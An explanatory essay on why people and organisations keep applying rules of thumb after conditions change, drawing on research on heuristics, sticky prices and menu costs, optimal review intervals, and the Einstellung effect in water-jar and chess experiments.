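# Why agents keep applying rules after the circumstances that justified them have changed

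## What it means for a rule to outlive its reasons

People and organisations make many routine decisions by rule. A rule saves them the work of deciding afresh each time because they take certain facts for granted. When those facts change, they often keep following the rule, sometimes for years. Psychologists, economists and organisational researchers have studied this persistence, mostly separately, and they disagree about how much of it is a mistake.

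Suppose a shop sells 100 units a week and its supplier takes six weeks to deliver, so the owner orders each week's goods six weeks before she needs them. Then the supplier opens a warehouse nearby and starts delivering in one week. The owner still orders six weeks ahead, so her goods arrive five weeks early, and 500 units she doesn't need yet sit in the back room.

Inventory specialists call the six in this story a planned lead time. *How to think about planned lead times* (2022) defines it as a control parameter, the time a planner allows for a production, transport or replenishment activity. Once chosen, the number stays in force until somebody changes it. *A longitudinal study of material planning applications in manufacturing companies*, which draws on surveys of Swedish firms in 1993, 1999 and 2005, reports that firms commonly set order quantities and safety stocks by judgement and experience,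 and review their planning parameters relatively infrequently. So the shop is a realistic case, though the surveys do not establish that any of the Swedish settings were out of date.

The owner's practice is a *heuristic*, a simple rule for deciding that ignores some of the available information, such as the dates on her delivery notes. A *regime* is a period in which the facts that determine how well a rule works stay roughly the same. For the shop, those facts include the delivery time, the pace of sales and the cost of storage. A new regime began when the delivery time dropped from six weeks to one. *Stickiness* is continued use of a rule after a regime change has made another available rule better. If the supplier charged so much for one-week delivery that the old slow service remained the better buy, the owner would be right to keep ordering six weeks ahead, and her rule would not be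 sticky.

*Review cost* is the time, attention, information and disruption involved in re-examining a rule and replacing it. *Excess stickiness* is a rule's persistence beyond what the burden of noticing, thinking and switching would justify.

Some invented figures show the difference between stickiness and excess stickiness. Suppose storage costs 10 pence per unit per week, so the 500 surplus units waste £50 a week, or £2,600 a year, and a proper review of the ordering rule would take £400 worth of the owner's time. If she knew about the new warehouse, the review would pay for itself in eight weeks. But she doesn't know. If she puts the chance of such a change at one in twenty, a review is worth an expected £130 over the coming year, so she is right to leave the rule alone even though it is in fact wrong. (A phone call to the supplier might cost less than £130, in which case checking would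 be worthwhile.) Once the supplier emails her about the warehouse, her stickiness is excessive if she still leaves the rule alone, even though the rule and the waste haven't changed. Whether an agent has been foolish therefore depends not only on the size of the loss but also on what the agent could have known and what it would have cost to find out.

### Ecological rationality

The shop owner follows the same rule as before but gets a worse result, because the result always depended on the supplier as well. Gigerenzer and Brighton, in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), call the general version of this point *ecological rationality*: the accuracy of a heuristic always depends on the structure of the environment. One of their examples is how a baseball outfielder catches a ball. He fixes his gaze on it, runs, and adjusts his speed so that the angle of his gaze stays constant. If the ball is already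 high in the air, this brings him to where it comes down, and he can ignore wind, spin and distance.

Their more exact example is a heuristic called take-the-best. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person goes through the available cues (does the city have a top-division football team, and so on) in order of how often each cue has pointed the right way, stops at the first cue on which the cities differ, and picks the city it favours. Averaged over 20 studies, this procedure predicted more accurately than multiple regression, while looking up 2.4 cues per decision against 7.7. Gigerenzer and Brighton explain the result by splitting prediction error into parts:

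total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the distance between the true pattern and what a method would infer on average over many samples. Variance is how much the method's inferences differ from one sample to the next. A method that estimates many weights from few observations picks up accidents in the data, so its variance is high. Take-the-best leaves out most of the data, so it avoids some of those accidents.

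Whether that works depends on the environment. The two researchers compared take-the-best with a more laborious version that accounts for how the cues depend on one another. Take-the-best predicted better in an artificial environment where every cue was strongly tied to the right answer, but worse in another where the cues were unrelated and each one outweighed all the lesser ones combined. Someone who moved from the first environment to the second would lose the advantage while still following exactly the same method.

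Marewski and Hoffrage (2021), in *The Winds of Change*, apply the idea to sudden upheaval. They imagine a Sioux man, born in 1860, who learns to gain status by doing what respected warriors do, which includes stealing horses from other tribes. On the reservation, the same kind of imitation leads him to prison. This example doesn't show how often such things happen, but it illustrates how a rule can turn from an asset into a danger while its user does what he always did. Kaaronen and colleagues, in *Rules of thumb, from Holocene to Anthropocene*, expect something similar to happen to traditional knowledge on a larger scale. Finnish farmers timed the sowing of flax by the flowering of the bird cherry, and Javanese villagers predicted the start of the rains from the buds of a wild yam. The forecast is plausible because such rules depend on natural events keeping their usual order, which climate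 change may disturb.

How much a rule assumes depends partly on its wording. "Order as far ahead as the supplier needs" would still have been correct after the new warehouse opened. "Order six weeks ahead" is quicker to use, but it gives only the number that was right when the rule was written and omits the reason for it, so it becomes outdated when the supplier's lead time changes.

Software engineers have many rules of the second sort, and *My heuristics are wrong. What now?* (Brooker, 2026) discusses what to do when they expire all at once. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services with a long career behind him, thinks many of the rules he and his peers built up are no longer correct. These include rules about what makes a system maintainable, where the boundaries between services should go, and how the cost of writing code compares with the cost of adopting somebody else's library.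 The last is the clearest example, because advice to reuse a library depends on a cost comparison that can flip when writing code becomes cheap, even though the advice still sounds wise. Brooker calls the change "an extinction-level event for rules of thumb" and attributes it to "the new tools", which he doesn't name, though his own work is on AI agents. He had seen the problem on a smaller scale in experienced colleagues who never adjusted their designs to cloud computing, solid-state drives or faster networks.

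The essay is one well-placed observer's testimony and contains no measurements. Brooker's advice is still more careful than the slogan, because he thinks some of the old rules hold. He wants senior engineers to make the effort to find out which ones, and he thinks the only way is to build things with the new tools, run many small experiments and "update your constants".

### Behaviour that resembles stickiness

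A rule can persist even though it was bad from the start. Bröder and Newell (2008), in *Challenging some common beliefs*, describe a stock-picking game in which 38% of the players kept paying for a piece of information that was objectively useless. The game had not changed, so their rule can't have been a good one that became outdated. A shop would be making the same mistake if it had always ordered six weeks ahead from a supplier who had always delivered within one week.

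This distinction isn't entirely clear. Outside the laboratory, more information about a company is usually worth having, so the players may have arrived with a sound habit. Bröder and Newell suspect that people feel safe when they use everything available and have to learn that they can ignore some of it. On that reading, there was a regime change when the players entered the laboratory. Experimenters can avoid the ambiguity by teaching the old rule themselves, because they then know when and why it used to work.

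Sunk costs can also keep a rule in place. Suppose the shop's owner paid £20,000 to fit out the back room for six weeks of stock, and keeps it full because she cannot bear to see it empty. This differs from stickiness, because a sticky owner would order six weeks ahead even if she had never spent the money. The room may also give her a good reason to continue, if owning it makes storage almost free, but that reason depends on future costs, not on the £20,000.

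Attachment to a factual belief is harder to separate, because it can also be a cause of stickiness. One test is to ask the owner how long her supplier takes. If she answers "six weeks" and dismisses the delivery notes, the problem is her belief, and her ordering follows sensibly from it. If she answers "one week" and then places her usual order, her belief is up to date but she is still following the old rule.

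The belief can also lag when circumstances stay the same and people only learn more about them. Grass, Schirmer and Siemers (2025), in *Sticky Models*, showed participants 40 past projects, each marked as a success or a failure. One group first saw only each project's colour, and the other saw only its playing-card suit. Then both groups saw the same 40 projects with both features. Colour predicted success on its own but added nothing once the suit was known. Even so, participants who had started with colour put its effect on the chance of success 2.6 percentage points higher than the other group did, a difference of about 50%, and were 10 percentage points more likely to say that colour mattered at all. Only those who spent relatively little time on the second stage, compared with the first, showed the lag. Participants' choices between projects showed a similar pattern, but the results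 were noisier and some of the differences were not statistically significant.

### The comparison a test needs

A fair test of stickiness compares an agent's behaviour after a change with a matched case in which nothing changed, and with an agent who never learned the old rule. Using the old rule in a new regime is not enough to show stickiness, because the new regime may be hard for anyone or the agent may be tired.

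Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, reanalysed an experiment by Bröder and Schiffer that has all these parts. Participants made 160 choices about which of three companies' shares would pay best. They could buy information on four cues, and each item they bought cut their gain by 4%. In one environment, take-the-best earned more. In the other, buying more information and weighing all the cues together earned more. After 80 choices, the experimenters switched half of the participants to the other environment. Rieskamp inferred each person's strategy from their choices. The percentages below are the proportions of participants using the better strategy.

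| Environment | Newcomers (first 80 choices) | Same environment throughout (second 80) | Switched from the other environment (second 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing all cues pays better | 58% | 70% | 27% |
| Take-the-best pays better | 79% | 77% | 65% |

In the first row, each comparison group rules out a different explanation for why only 27% of the switched participants used the better strategy. Boredom after 80 choices does not explain it, because 70% of the people who stayed in the same environment used the better strategy after just as many. Those people had had twice as long to learn that environment, but 58% of the newcomers used the better strategy without the extra time, so a lack of learning time does not explain the 27% either. The remaining explanation is that the switched participants had learned take-the-best first. About 73% of them were still using it, compared with 77%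 of the participants for whom it was still the right choice.

The result in the second row is weaker, and analyses of it conflict. Rieskamp found that most people who moved in the other direction adopted take-the-best. Bröder and Schiffer, who had allowed for several more cue-weighing strategies, found no such switch, and Bröder and Newell report that people were, if anything, more likely to persist with cue-weighing strategies. Researchers can't observe strategies directly, so their estimates of persistence depend on which strategies they include in the analysis. The original experimenters also gave half of the switched participants a hint that the environment had changed, but Bröder and Newell report that it barely helped.

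None of this shows that participants stuck with their strategies too long. A participant who was doing well with take-the-best could find out whether weighing all the cues had become better only by buying more information, at 4% an item. The percentages don't show whether that review was worth the cost.

Comparisons with newcomers are useful outside the laboratory too. Handel (2014), in *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets*, studied about 8,000 employees of a large American firm that replaced its health plans and made everyone choose afresh. From the next year on, employees who did nothing kept the plan they had. That year, the extra premium for the more comprehensive cover rose by $2,000. People who joined the firm that year had to choose at the new prices, and they were much less likely to take the comprehensive cover than people who had joined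 a year earlier, many of whom already held it by default. The two groups had about 1,500 members each and were almost identical demographically, so a difference in preferences is unlikely to explain the gap. Using a statistical model of health risk and attitudes to risk, Handel estimated the average loss from inertia at $2,032 a year. He counted as inertia both never reconsidering a plan and being put off by the trouble of switching, so the figure measures how much money employees lost by staying put, but not how much of their inertia was excessive.

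Handel's study also shows that "better", in the definition of stickiness, has to mean better for the individual agent. He estimated that if inertia fell by three quarters, healthier employees would leave the comprehensive plan, its premiums would rise, and employees as a whole would be worse off by the equivalent of 8% of premiums.

### The names the evidence goes by

"Heuristic stickiness" is not an established term, and little research uses it. The evidence appears under older names, several of which imply a theory of the cause. Psychologists speak of the Einstellung effect when people use a practised method although a better one is available. Clinicians use the older word *perseveration* for patients' thoughts or responses that keep returning after the occasion for them has passed. William McGuire introduced *cognitive inertia* in 1960 for the delay before new information affects a person's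 related opinions, and later writers extended it to companies that kept a failing strategy. Economists speak of nominal rigidity when prices stay the same while costs and demand change. Even a price resembles a rule of thumb, because somebody worked it out once and then left it in force, much like the shop's six weeks.

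## Why prices stay put, and how far the comparison with rules goes

A price is easier to study than most rules of thumb. It is a single public number that statistical agencies record every month, so economists can see how long it stays the same while costs change. They also have exact theories of why a sensible seller would leave it unchanged, and much of that reasoning applies to the shop owner and her six weeks.

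### What keeps a price in place

A restaurant that raises its prices has to print new menus, so economists use the term *menu cost* for any fixed cost a seller pays each time it changes a price. Zbaracki, Ritson and colleagues, in *Managerial and Customer Costs of Price Adjustment* (2004), credit the theory to two 1985 papers, one by George Akerlof and Janet Yellen and the other by Gregory Mankiw. In the simplest version, the seller always knows which price would be best today, but changes to it only if the extra profit would be larger than the menu cost. The price therefore stays the same while it is close to the best price, then moves all the way there in one step.

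Other models leave this comparison out. In John Taylor's 1980 model, every price lasts for a fixed time. In Guillermo Calvo's 1983 model, each seller has the same fixed chance of changing its price in any period, however wrong the price has become. If the chance is 10% a month, a price lasts ten months on average, but about 35% of prices are still in place after ten months. Real sellers don't change prices at random, but the assumption makes the mathematics of a whole economy much easier, and central banks commonly use models of this type.

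Sellers in Taylor's and Calvo's models use *time-dependent review*, which means they reconsider on a schedule (a random one in Calvo's case) regardless of what has happened. Sellers in menu-cost models use *state-dependent review*. They reconsider when the gap between the current price or rule and the best available one seems large enough.

In 2002, Mankiw and Ricardo Reis instead placed the cost in finding out what the price should be. *When and what to learn in a changing world* (Barilla, 2025) describes this approach as inattentiveness with a fixed cost of observation. A seller that pays to look at the market only occasionally relies on old information in between. It could change its price every week and still be out of date if it had planned those changes from last year's costs. The shop owner has the same kind of problem. Her menu cost is close to zero, because she only has to write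 a different date on the order, but she doesn't have the news about the warehouse.

### Why a small error costs little

A menu cost of a few pence might seem too small to matter. It can matter because a slightly wrong price is so cheap to keep. At the best price, profit is at the top of a hill, and the top of a hill is level. (If it sloped, the seller could earn more by moving uphill.) The first small step away from the top therefore loses almost nothing, and each further step loses more than the one before. Close to the top,

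lost profit ≈ (k/2)x²

where x is the gap between the actual price and the best one, and k measures how sharply the hill curves. Doubling the gap makes the loss four times as large.

In *Large shocks travel fast*, Cavallo, Lippi and Miyahara (2024) assume that a 1% price rise reduces a seller's sales by about 6%. A price 1% away from the best one then loses about 0.15% of the maximum profit. For a 10% gap, a quadratic approximation gives a loss of 15%, but their full profit function gives about 10% if the price is too high and 22% if it is too low. Pricing too low is worse because the seller sells many units at a small margin, which is less profitable than selling fewer at a larger one.

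So a seller may sensibly leave a price several per cent from its most profitable level to avoid a small cost. The theory attracted so much interest because the effects on everyone else can be large. If many sellers leave their prices unchanged after a fall in demand, each loses little, but production and employment can fall a good deal.

### How often to review

The same square gives a formula for how often to review. Suppose the best price, or the best setting of some rule, drifts away from the current one by d in each period. After t periods the gap is dt, and the agent is losing (k/2)(dt)² per period. Over T periods these losses add up to kd²T³/6. The agent then pays a review cost F, resets to the current optimum, and the cycle starts again. Its average cost per period is

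kd²T²/6 + F/T

Waiting longer raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest where the two effects balance, at kd²T/3 = F/T², which gives

T = (3F/(kd²))^(1/3)

With k = 6, d = 0.1 and F = 20, the agent should review every 10 periods. If the drift doubles, the interval falls to about 6.3 periods, so the agent reviews more often but not twice as often. If the review cost rises eightfold, the interval only doubles.

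In the first example, the errors made over ten periods cost 10 and the review that ends them costs 20. This doesn't mean the agent reviews too often. At the best interval, the review always costs twice as much as the errors, whatever the numbers are, because the errors would have grown if the agent had waited. With an interval of 20 periods, they would cost 80.

The agent doesn't need to get the interval exactly right. Reviewing every 8 or every 12 periods costs less than 5% more than reviewing every 10. A round figure such as "once a year" may therefore be nearly as good as the ideal interval, and it saves the agent the thought of working that interval out.

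An agent that can foresee the drift should review less often. A seller who expects its costs to keep rising can set a price that starts a little too high, is right halfway through the interval, and ends a little too low. The price is never as far off, so the errors over any given interval cost a quarter as much, and the best interval in the example rises from 10 periods to about 16.

Rules often fail suddenly rather than gradually, as the shop's did. The owner's figures were a one-in-twenty chance each year of a change that wastes £2,600 a year, and £400 for a review. If she reviews every T years, the change will on average come about halfway through the interval, so the expected waste per interval is roughly 0.05 × T × £2,600 × T/2, or £65T². Her average cost per year, in pounds, is 65T + 400/T, which is lowest when T is about two and a half years. She can skip the review this year, but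 if she waits ten years between reviews, her average cost will be more than twice the minimum.

### What a price change really costs

Economists long argued about menu costs without having measured them. *The Magnitude of Menu Costs* (Levy, Bergen and colleagues, 1997) used records from five large American supermarket chains, where observers had timed each step of a price change with stopwatches. In four of the chains, an average store changed about 3,900 prices a week and spent $105,887 a year on the labour, new tags, supervision and mistakes involved. This was $0.52 per price change, or 0.70% of the store's revenue. Because supermarkets have thin profit margins, it was also 35% of the store's net margin.

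The fifth chain operated in a state whose law required a price tag on each individual item. Each price change cost it $1.33, and it changed the prices of 6.3% of its products a week, compared with 15.7% at the other four chains. The chains also differed in other ways, so a comparison within the fifth chain is more convincing. The law exempted 400 of its products, and the chain changed 21% of those prices each week. The exempt products had the same managers and stores as the rest, though they may have been unusual in other ways.

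The observers worked for a company that sold electronic shelf labels, so they had a reason to make paper ones look expensive. Levy and colleagues doubt that this distorted the figures much, because supermarket staff took part in the timing and managers checked the results against their own. The researchers also left out items that looked inflated and several real costs that they couldn't measure in dollars.

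These supermarkets faced higher costs on 800 to 1,000 products each week and adjusted 70–80% of those prices immediately. Levy and colleagues think the stores delayed the remaining 20–30% because changing those prices would not have paid for itself.

Printing and labelling turned out to be the smallest part of the cost at the manufacturer that Zbaracki and colleagues studied. It sold 8,000 products for maintaining machinery, mostly to manufacturers and distributors. The researchers interviewed its staff, sat in on meetings and added up the time that people spent on prices in 1997:

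| Type of cost | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Printing and distributing price sheets | $43,380 | 3.6% |
| Managers' time: gathering information, deciding, explaining the decision internally | $280,150 | 23.0% |
| Customers: preparing the announcement and negotiating with those who objected | $892,915 | 73.4% |

Zbaracki and colleagues put the total at 1.22% of revenue. That implies revenue of about $100 million, but they call the company a one-billion-dollar firm, so the proportions in the table are safer to use than the percentage. This is only one company, but menu costs were such a small share of the total that a study of them alone would have missed nearly all of the cost.

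The company changed its list prices once a year. It collected information from January to July, set the prices between late summer and November, and gave its largest customers time to publish them in January. It could have changed prices at other times for almost no printing cost, and sometimes had strong reasons to, but it still waited for the annual change.

This fits time-dependent review with a large F. It also shows a weakness in the formula, which uses the same F for every review. Zbaracki and colleagues found that many of the managerial and customer costs rose faster than the size of the change. Something similar is probably true of rules. Moving an order from six weeks ahead to five, for example, takes less explaining than abandoning advance orders.

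### The inflation of 2021–2023 as a test

In calm years it is hard to tell whether sellers review prices by schedule or by need, because the two kinds of model make nearly the same predictions. After a large shock, sellers who keep to a schedule will change prices by larger amounts but no more often, while sellers who review by need will also change them more often. For most rich countries, the jump in energy and other costs after the pandemic was the first shock in decades large enough to show the difference.

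Early evidence favoured the view that firms change prices on a schedule. *Price-Setting During the Covid Era* (Montag and Villar, 2022), which analysed the prices behind the American consumer price index, reported that firms had mainly altered the size of their price changes, while the frequency had changed comparatively little. Later data overturned that reading. *Post-Pandemic Price Flexibility in the U.S.* (Montag and Villar, 2026), using data up to August 2024, reported that the share of prices that changed in a typical month rose from about 10% before the pandemic to just over 20% in early 2022, then fell to about 13%.

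Much the same happened in Europe a little later. *Consumer Price Stickiness in the Euro Area During an Inflation Surge* (Gautier, Conflitti and colleagues, 2026) used around 190 million price records from nine countries. In an average month before the pandemic, 8% of prices changed. This share averaged 12% in 2022, reached nearly 16% in January 2023, and was close to its old level by the end of 2024, though services took longer to settle. The average size of increases and decreases hardly changed. Prices of products that depended heavily on imported energy reacted more strongly, as one would expect if sellers were responding to the gap.

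Cavallo and colleagues made the test harder by fitting their model only to food and drink prices from before 2022, then checking whether it could account for what followed. Sellers in the model can have any degree of state dependence, which is estimated from the sizes of past price changes. Sellers who act only when the gap is large make few tiny changes, while those who act at random make many tiny ones and a few huge ones. The pre-2022 data pointed to substantial state dependence in every country. When the researchers added a 20% rise in costs to the model, the frequency of price changes rose sharply, by about as much as it had in reality. Cost rises of 10% and 15% multiplied the frequency by 1.5 and 2. The model was less accurate about timing, because its prices absorbed the shock faster than real prices did.

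All but one of these studies infer the best price from prices themselves. The exception, *Micro and Macro Cost-Price Dynamics in Normal Times and During Inflation Surges* (Gagliardone, Gertler and colleagues, 2026), uses the production costs of most Belgian manufacturers from 1999 to 2023 to estimate each firm's gap more directly. While the gap was small, its size made little difference to how often a firm changed its price, as in Calvo's model. Once the gap passed about 20% in either direction, the frequency rose steeply. Given the actual cost increases, Calvo's model accounted for inflation in normal times but for only about two-thirds of the surge.

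Many firms therefore seem to combine the two kinds of review, following a routine in ordinary years and overriding it after large shocks. Some may also have changed their method. Bunn, Bloom and colleagues (2026) surveyed British firms in *State and Time-Dependent Pricing*. Since 2023, 54% have reported state-dependent pricing, up from 44% in 2019. Firms with state-dependent pricing adjusted their prices faster after cost shocks than other firms did, and the difference was greater for larger shocks.

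The American figures are a reason not to take the menu-cost model too literally. Montag and Villar fitted a standard version to prices from before the pandemic. It predicted that the monthly frequency of price changes would rise by a few percentage points, but the frequency rose by more than ten. The model also implied that, with nearly every firm raising prices, cuts would become rarer and the sizes of price changes would become more alike. Instead, cuts became slightly more common, and the spread of sizes did not narrow. To match the average frequency after the pandemic, they had to assume smaller menu costs and larger shocks to individual firms. If menu costs did fall, a crisis can make reviewing prices easier as well as more valuable. That would make sense where most of the menu cost lies in persuading customers, who may argue less when everybody's prices are going up.

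### From prices to rules

Most of the terms carry over:

| Prices | Rules |
|---|---|
| The posted price | The rule in use, such as "order six weeks ahead" |
| The most profitable price at today's costs | The best available rule in the current regime |
| The loss from a price gap | How much better the best available rule would do |
| Menu, managerial and customer costs | Review cost |
| A yearly pricing season | Time-dependent review |
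| Repricing when the margin gets too thin | State-dependent review |

The comparison is closest when the rule is a number, like the shop's six weeks. Even then, the loss can grow differently with the size of the error. Every surplus unit costs the owner the same to store, so ordering one week too early wastes £10 a week and ordering five weeks too early wastes £50. Her profit falls in proportion to her error, whereas a price-setter loses very little from a small error, so the cube-root formula would give her the wrong interval.

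Other rules pose a more basic difficulty, because people often can't say which rule they are following, whereas a seller knows its own price. Even researchers analysing the share-picking experiment disagreed about which strategies its participants had used.

The agent may not know what would replace the rule, either. The alternative to a price of £5 is another number, and when costs rise the seller usually knows which way to move. Reusing somebody else's software library and writing new code don't lie on a scale like that. The many small experiments that Brooker recommends are, in effect, effort spent searching for a replacement.

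This affects state-dependent review most of all. The menu-cost seller already knows the size of the gap and pays only to close it. Someone with an old rule may have to find the alternative and try it out before learning that there is a gap, and by then they have done most of the work of the review. They can't wait until the gap is large enough, because they can't see it. They need an easily noticed sign that something is wrong, like an email from the supplier or an overflowing back room, and they still have to judge whether it reflects a real change. The manufacturers in 2022 had an unusually good sign in their energy bills. Their quick response is evidence that firms act on large, visible gaps, but we can learn little from it about how fast anyone corrects a rule whose failure is hard to see.

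### When thinking is the expensive part

Some newer models come closer to rules because the agent in them doesn't know the best action. Cosmin Ilut and Rosen Valchev published one in 2023 about how households decide what to spend and save. *Behavioral Sticky Prices* (Rebelo, Santana and Teles, 2024), which builds on that model, describes the household as having a belief about the right action in each situation and a degree of confidence in that belief. The household acts without further thought in familiar situations because its confidence is high. When a situation is unfamiliar, it can think, which takes effort and produces a better but still imperfect estimate, and it thinks harder when more is at stake.

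This removes an awkward feature of the menu-cost story, in which the seller must already know the best price to decide whether changing is worth the trouble. Ilut and Valchev's household can decide how much to think without knowing the answer. But its confidence comes from earlier thought about similar-looking situations, so it would probably reconsider quickly after a change that makes everything look unfamiliar and slowly after one that leaves everything looking the same.

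Barilla's model deals with the timing of such reconsideration. The world is in one of two states and switches between them at random. The agent can't see the state, or even how well it is doing, unless it pays a fixed cost to investigate plus an extra cost that depends on how much it learns. Between investigations it knows that its information is ageing. Its probability p that a given state holds moves back towards that state's long-run share of the time, π:

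p after t periods = e^(−λt)p + (1 − e^(−λt))π

where λ is the combined rate of switching in both directions. Suppose that the two states are equally common and each has about a 5% chance per month of giving way to the other. An agent who starts out 95% sure is only about 67% sure ten months later, although nothing has happened that it could see.

Barilla proves that the best policy must eventually settle into one of two patterns. The agent either stops investigating for good or investigates whenever its confidence falls to a certain level. Because confidence falls at a predictable speed, the second pattern produces reviews at regular intervals. This almost removes the distinction between the two kinds of review, since an agent responding to its own growing doubt seems from outside to be following a calendar. A schedule is therefore a reasonable policy for someone who learns nothing new without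 investigating, and it is not a sign of inattention.

The model also qualifies the cube-root formula, in which faster drift always means more frequent reviews. For Barilla's agent, more volatility can make reviews either more or less frequent. A review can reveal more, but its findings become outdated sooner, and an agent who expects them to be useless within days may do better to save the money and act on the long-run average. The formula leaves this out because its gap keeps growing for as long as the agent waits, so the agent never does better by stopping reviews altogether.

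In some cases, whether an agent keeps learning depends entirely on how much it knows at the start. A well-informed agent keeps paying for small updates indefinitely, while an otherwise identical agent that starts out very uncertain never investigates because the first investigation would cost too much. Barilla calls this a *learning trap*. It suggests that two firms could face the same costs and the same market, yet it could be sensible for one to keep its rules current and for the other to let them go out of date.

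As the fixed cost of investigating shrinks towards zero, the agent monitors constantly but gathers only enough information to keep confirming what it already believes, until a rare piece of news makes it switch to the opposite belief in one step. In this model, a long period without change followed by a sudden reversal is the best policy for an attentive agent, though it can look like stubbornness giving way. Barilla proves these results for a world with only two states and doesn't test them on data. Still, they show that an observer can't identify excess stickiness just from how long somebody held a view or how abruptly they dropped it.

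### Prices that stay put because buyers have habits

Rebelo and colleagues offer a different explanation of sticky prices, based on the effort of thinking. In their model the seller has no menu cost. Households have worked out roughly how much of each product to buy at its usual price, and they keep buying that amount out of habit. Some of these amounts are wrong, and because households make the same mistakes, some sellers get more demand than they would if households chose carefully. A new price makes households reconsider, so a seller who benefits from their mistake leaves its price alone.

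If costs rise sharply, every seller has to raise its price to avoid losses. If costs fall, the lucky sellers keep their prices where they are. Average prices therefore rise quickly and fall slowly. Economists have found this pattern in many markets and call it "rockets and feathers". Cavallo and colleagues get a similar asymmetry without assuming that buyers have habits, because in their model a price that is too low loses more profit than one that is too high. Rebelo and colleagues object that menu-cost models produce a large asymmetry only if menu costs are around 1% of revenue, which they consider implausible because it would be about a third of a grocer's operating income. Yet the supermarkets that Levy and colleagues studied spent 0.70% of revenue on changing prices, which was about a third of their net margin. If the two percentages measure the same thing, this weakens the objection.

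The habit model gets better support from an earlier finding that firms with unexpectedly high demand are less likely to change their prices, which a simple menu cost would not explain. Rebelo and colleagues also cite subscription prices, but only as suggestive evidence. Amazon Prime cost $79 a year in 2011 and went up only three times by 2022, to $139. When Netflix raised its standard price from $7.99 to $8.99 in 2014, it let existing subscribers pay the old price for two more years. Fear of angering customers would explain these cases just as well. The industrial buyers in Zbaracki and colleagues' study were paying attention, since negotiating with them was a large part of the cost of changing a price.

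In the habit model, a seller that keeps its old price after its costs fall is making the most profitable choice, so its price is not sticky in the sense used here for rules. The buyers would do better to think again, but they don't because they see the price they are used to.

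## How a repeated solution becomes the default

People also stick with an old method when a better one would take only seconds to find. In 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins showed this with arithmetic problems about jars of water. Each problem gives the capacities of three unmarked jars, A, B and C, and an exact amount to measure out. If the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100, the solver fills B, then pours from it to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100, or B − A − 2C.

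*On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (Shulman, 1951) describes the procedure. Participants started with six problems that only this long method, B − A − 2C, would solve. The next two also had a much shorter solution. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20, the long method still works, and so does filling A and pouring off C. Only the short method solved the problem after that, such as getting 25 from jars of 28, 76 and 3, where the long method gives 42. Both methods worked again in the last two problems.

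In one group of college freshmen, 77% of the solutions to the first two optional problems used the long method. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* that many of Luchins's participants called the problem that the long method could not solve insoluble. A control group that saw only that problem solved it quickly, so it was not hard in itself.

Luchins said that after the first practice problem, further practice made no difference, but he published no systematic evidence for this. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, tested the claim by giving 81 students between 0 and 40 practice problems. The students then worked through the same sequence of test problems:

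| Number of practice problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the short method on both of the first two optional problems | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Solved the problem that only the short method solves | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Used the short method on both of the last two optional problems | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

The groups were small, so the individual percentages are rough, but the trend is clear. One practice problem was enough to make most students overlook the shortcut. Many students failed a problem where the long method didn't work, but only after much more practice. Everyone who had done 5 or 10 practice problems solved it, but fewer than half of those who had done 40 did.

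Some theories of skill predict that flexibility will eventually recover, because a method that has become automatic frees attention for other things. Crooks and McNeil found no recovery within 40 practice problems. Tiredness might have contributed to the poor results after 40 problems, although those students still got 98% of their practice problems right and had become faster at them. A comparison group that first did 40 unrelated sums would have shown whether tiredness was a factor.

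### When the old method still works

Shulman had a good objection to the optional problems. A practised solver can finish one by the long method in a few seconds, so looking for a shortcut might take longer than the shortcut would save. Crooks and McNeil's timings partly support him. Students who did only one practice problem took 32 seconds on it, while those who did 40 took 18 seconds on the last. Practice therefore reduces the time a better method can save, while looking for one may take as long as before. But 18 seconds is more than Shulman assumed, and his objection doesn't apply when the long method fails.

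Other evidence suggests that people often choose not to look at alternatives while the old solution is good enough. In an experiment in *Information acquisition in Adapt/Exchange decisions* (Müller and Pohl, 2024), participants had to specify the part of a chocolate-wrapping machine that turns the bars over. They could modify the existing part, for instance a turning wheel, or replace it with a different kind, such as a belt. They knew about both options and could check whether each met the requirements. They checked the new part least often when the existing one was usable without problems, though even then a few people went straight to the new one.

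The way a problem is presented may matter too, but the evidence conflicts. *Einstellung defused* reports two experiments in which people used the long method significantly less with real jars at a sink than on paper. Shulman reports that Luchins and his wife, Edith, had tried real jars and water in 1950 with little success. They suspected that participants had brought along their attitudes towards school arithmetic.

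### Searching without seeing

People who do look for a better solution can still fail to find one because the old solution directs their attention. Bilalić and colleagues showed strong chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate and asked for the shorter one. The first was a well-known five-move sequence leading to a "smothered mate", in which a knight checkmates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. The other took three moves but was less familiar. All the players quickly found the familiar sequence and then said they were looking for a shorter one.

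The researchers then moved one piece so that the familiar sequence no longer worked. They showed this second position to the players who had missed the shorter solution, and to weaker players who had not seen the first position. The table shows how many found the three-move solution. A player's level is measured in standard deviations above the average chess player.

| Players | Level | Familiar solution available | Familiar solution removed |
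|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters | +5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | +4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | +3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | +2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | +1 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | average | not tested | 0% |

When the familiar solution was available, each group of strong players did about as well as players three standard deviations weaker did when it wasn't. A player that much weaker would have almost no chance of beating them in a game. The researchers found similar results with other positions, even when they asked for the best solution rather than the shortest.

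*Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008) recorded the eye movements of new groups of Candidate Masters to find out what they were doing while they searched. Nobody who saw the position with both solutions found the shorter one. These players said they were looking for alternatives, but their eyes stayed mostly on the squares and pieces involved in the smothered mate. The players who saw only the position without the familiar solution all found the shorter one. At first they looked equally at relevant and irrelevant squares, then concentrated on the relevant ones shortly before announcing the answer.

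Bilalić and colleagues describe this as a circle. A familiar feature brings a known solution to mind, the solution directs attention to the features that fit it, and those features make it look right. The player feels they are searching with an open mind. The effect can continue even after the old solution is no longer available. Experts who had first seen the position with both solutions took 78 seconds to find the shorter one after the familiar one was removed, while equally skilled experts who had not seen that version took 37 seconds.

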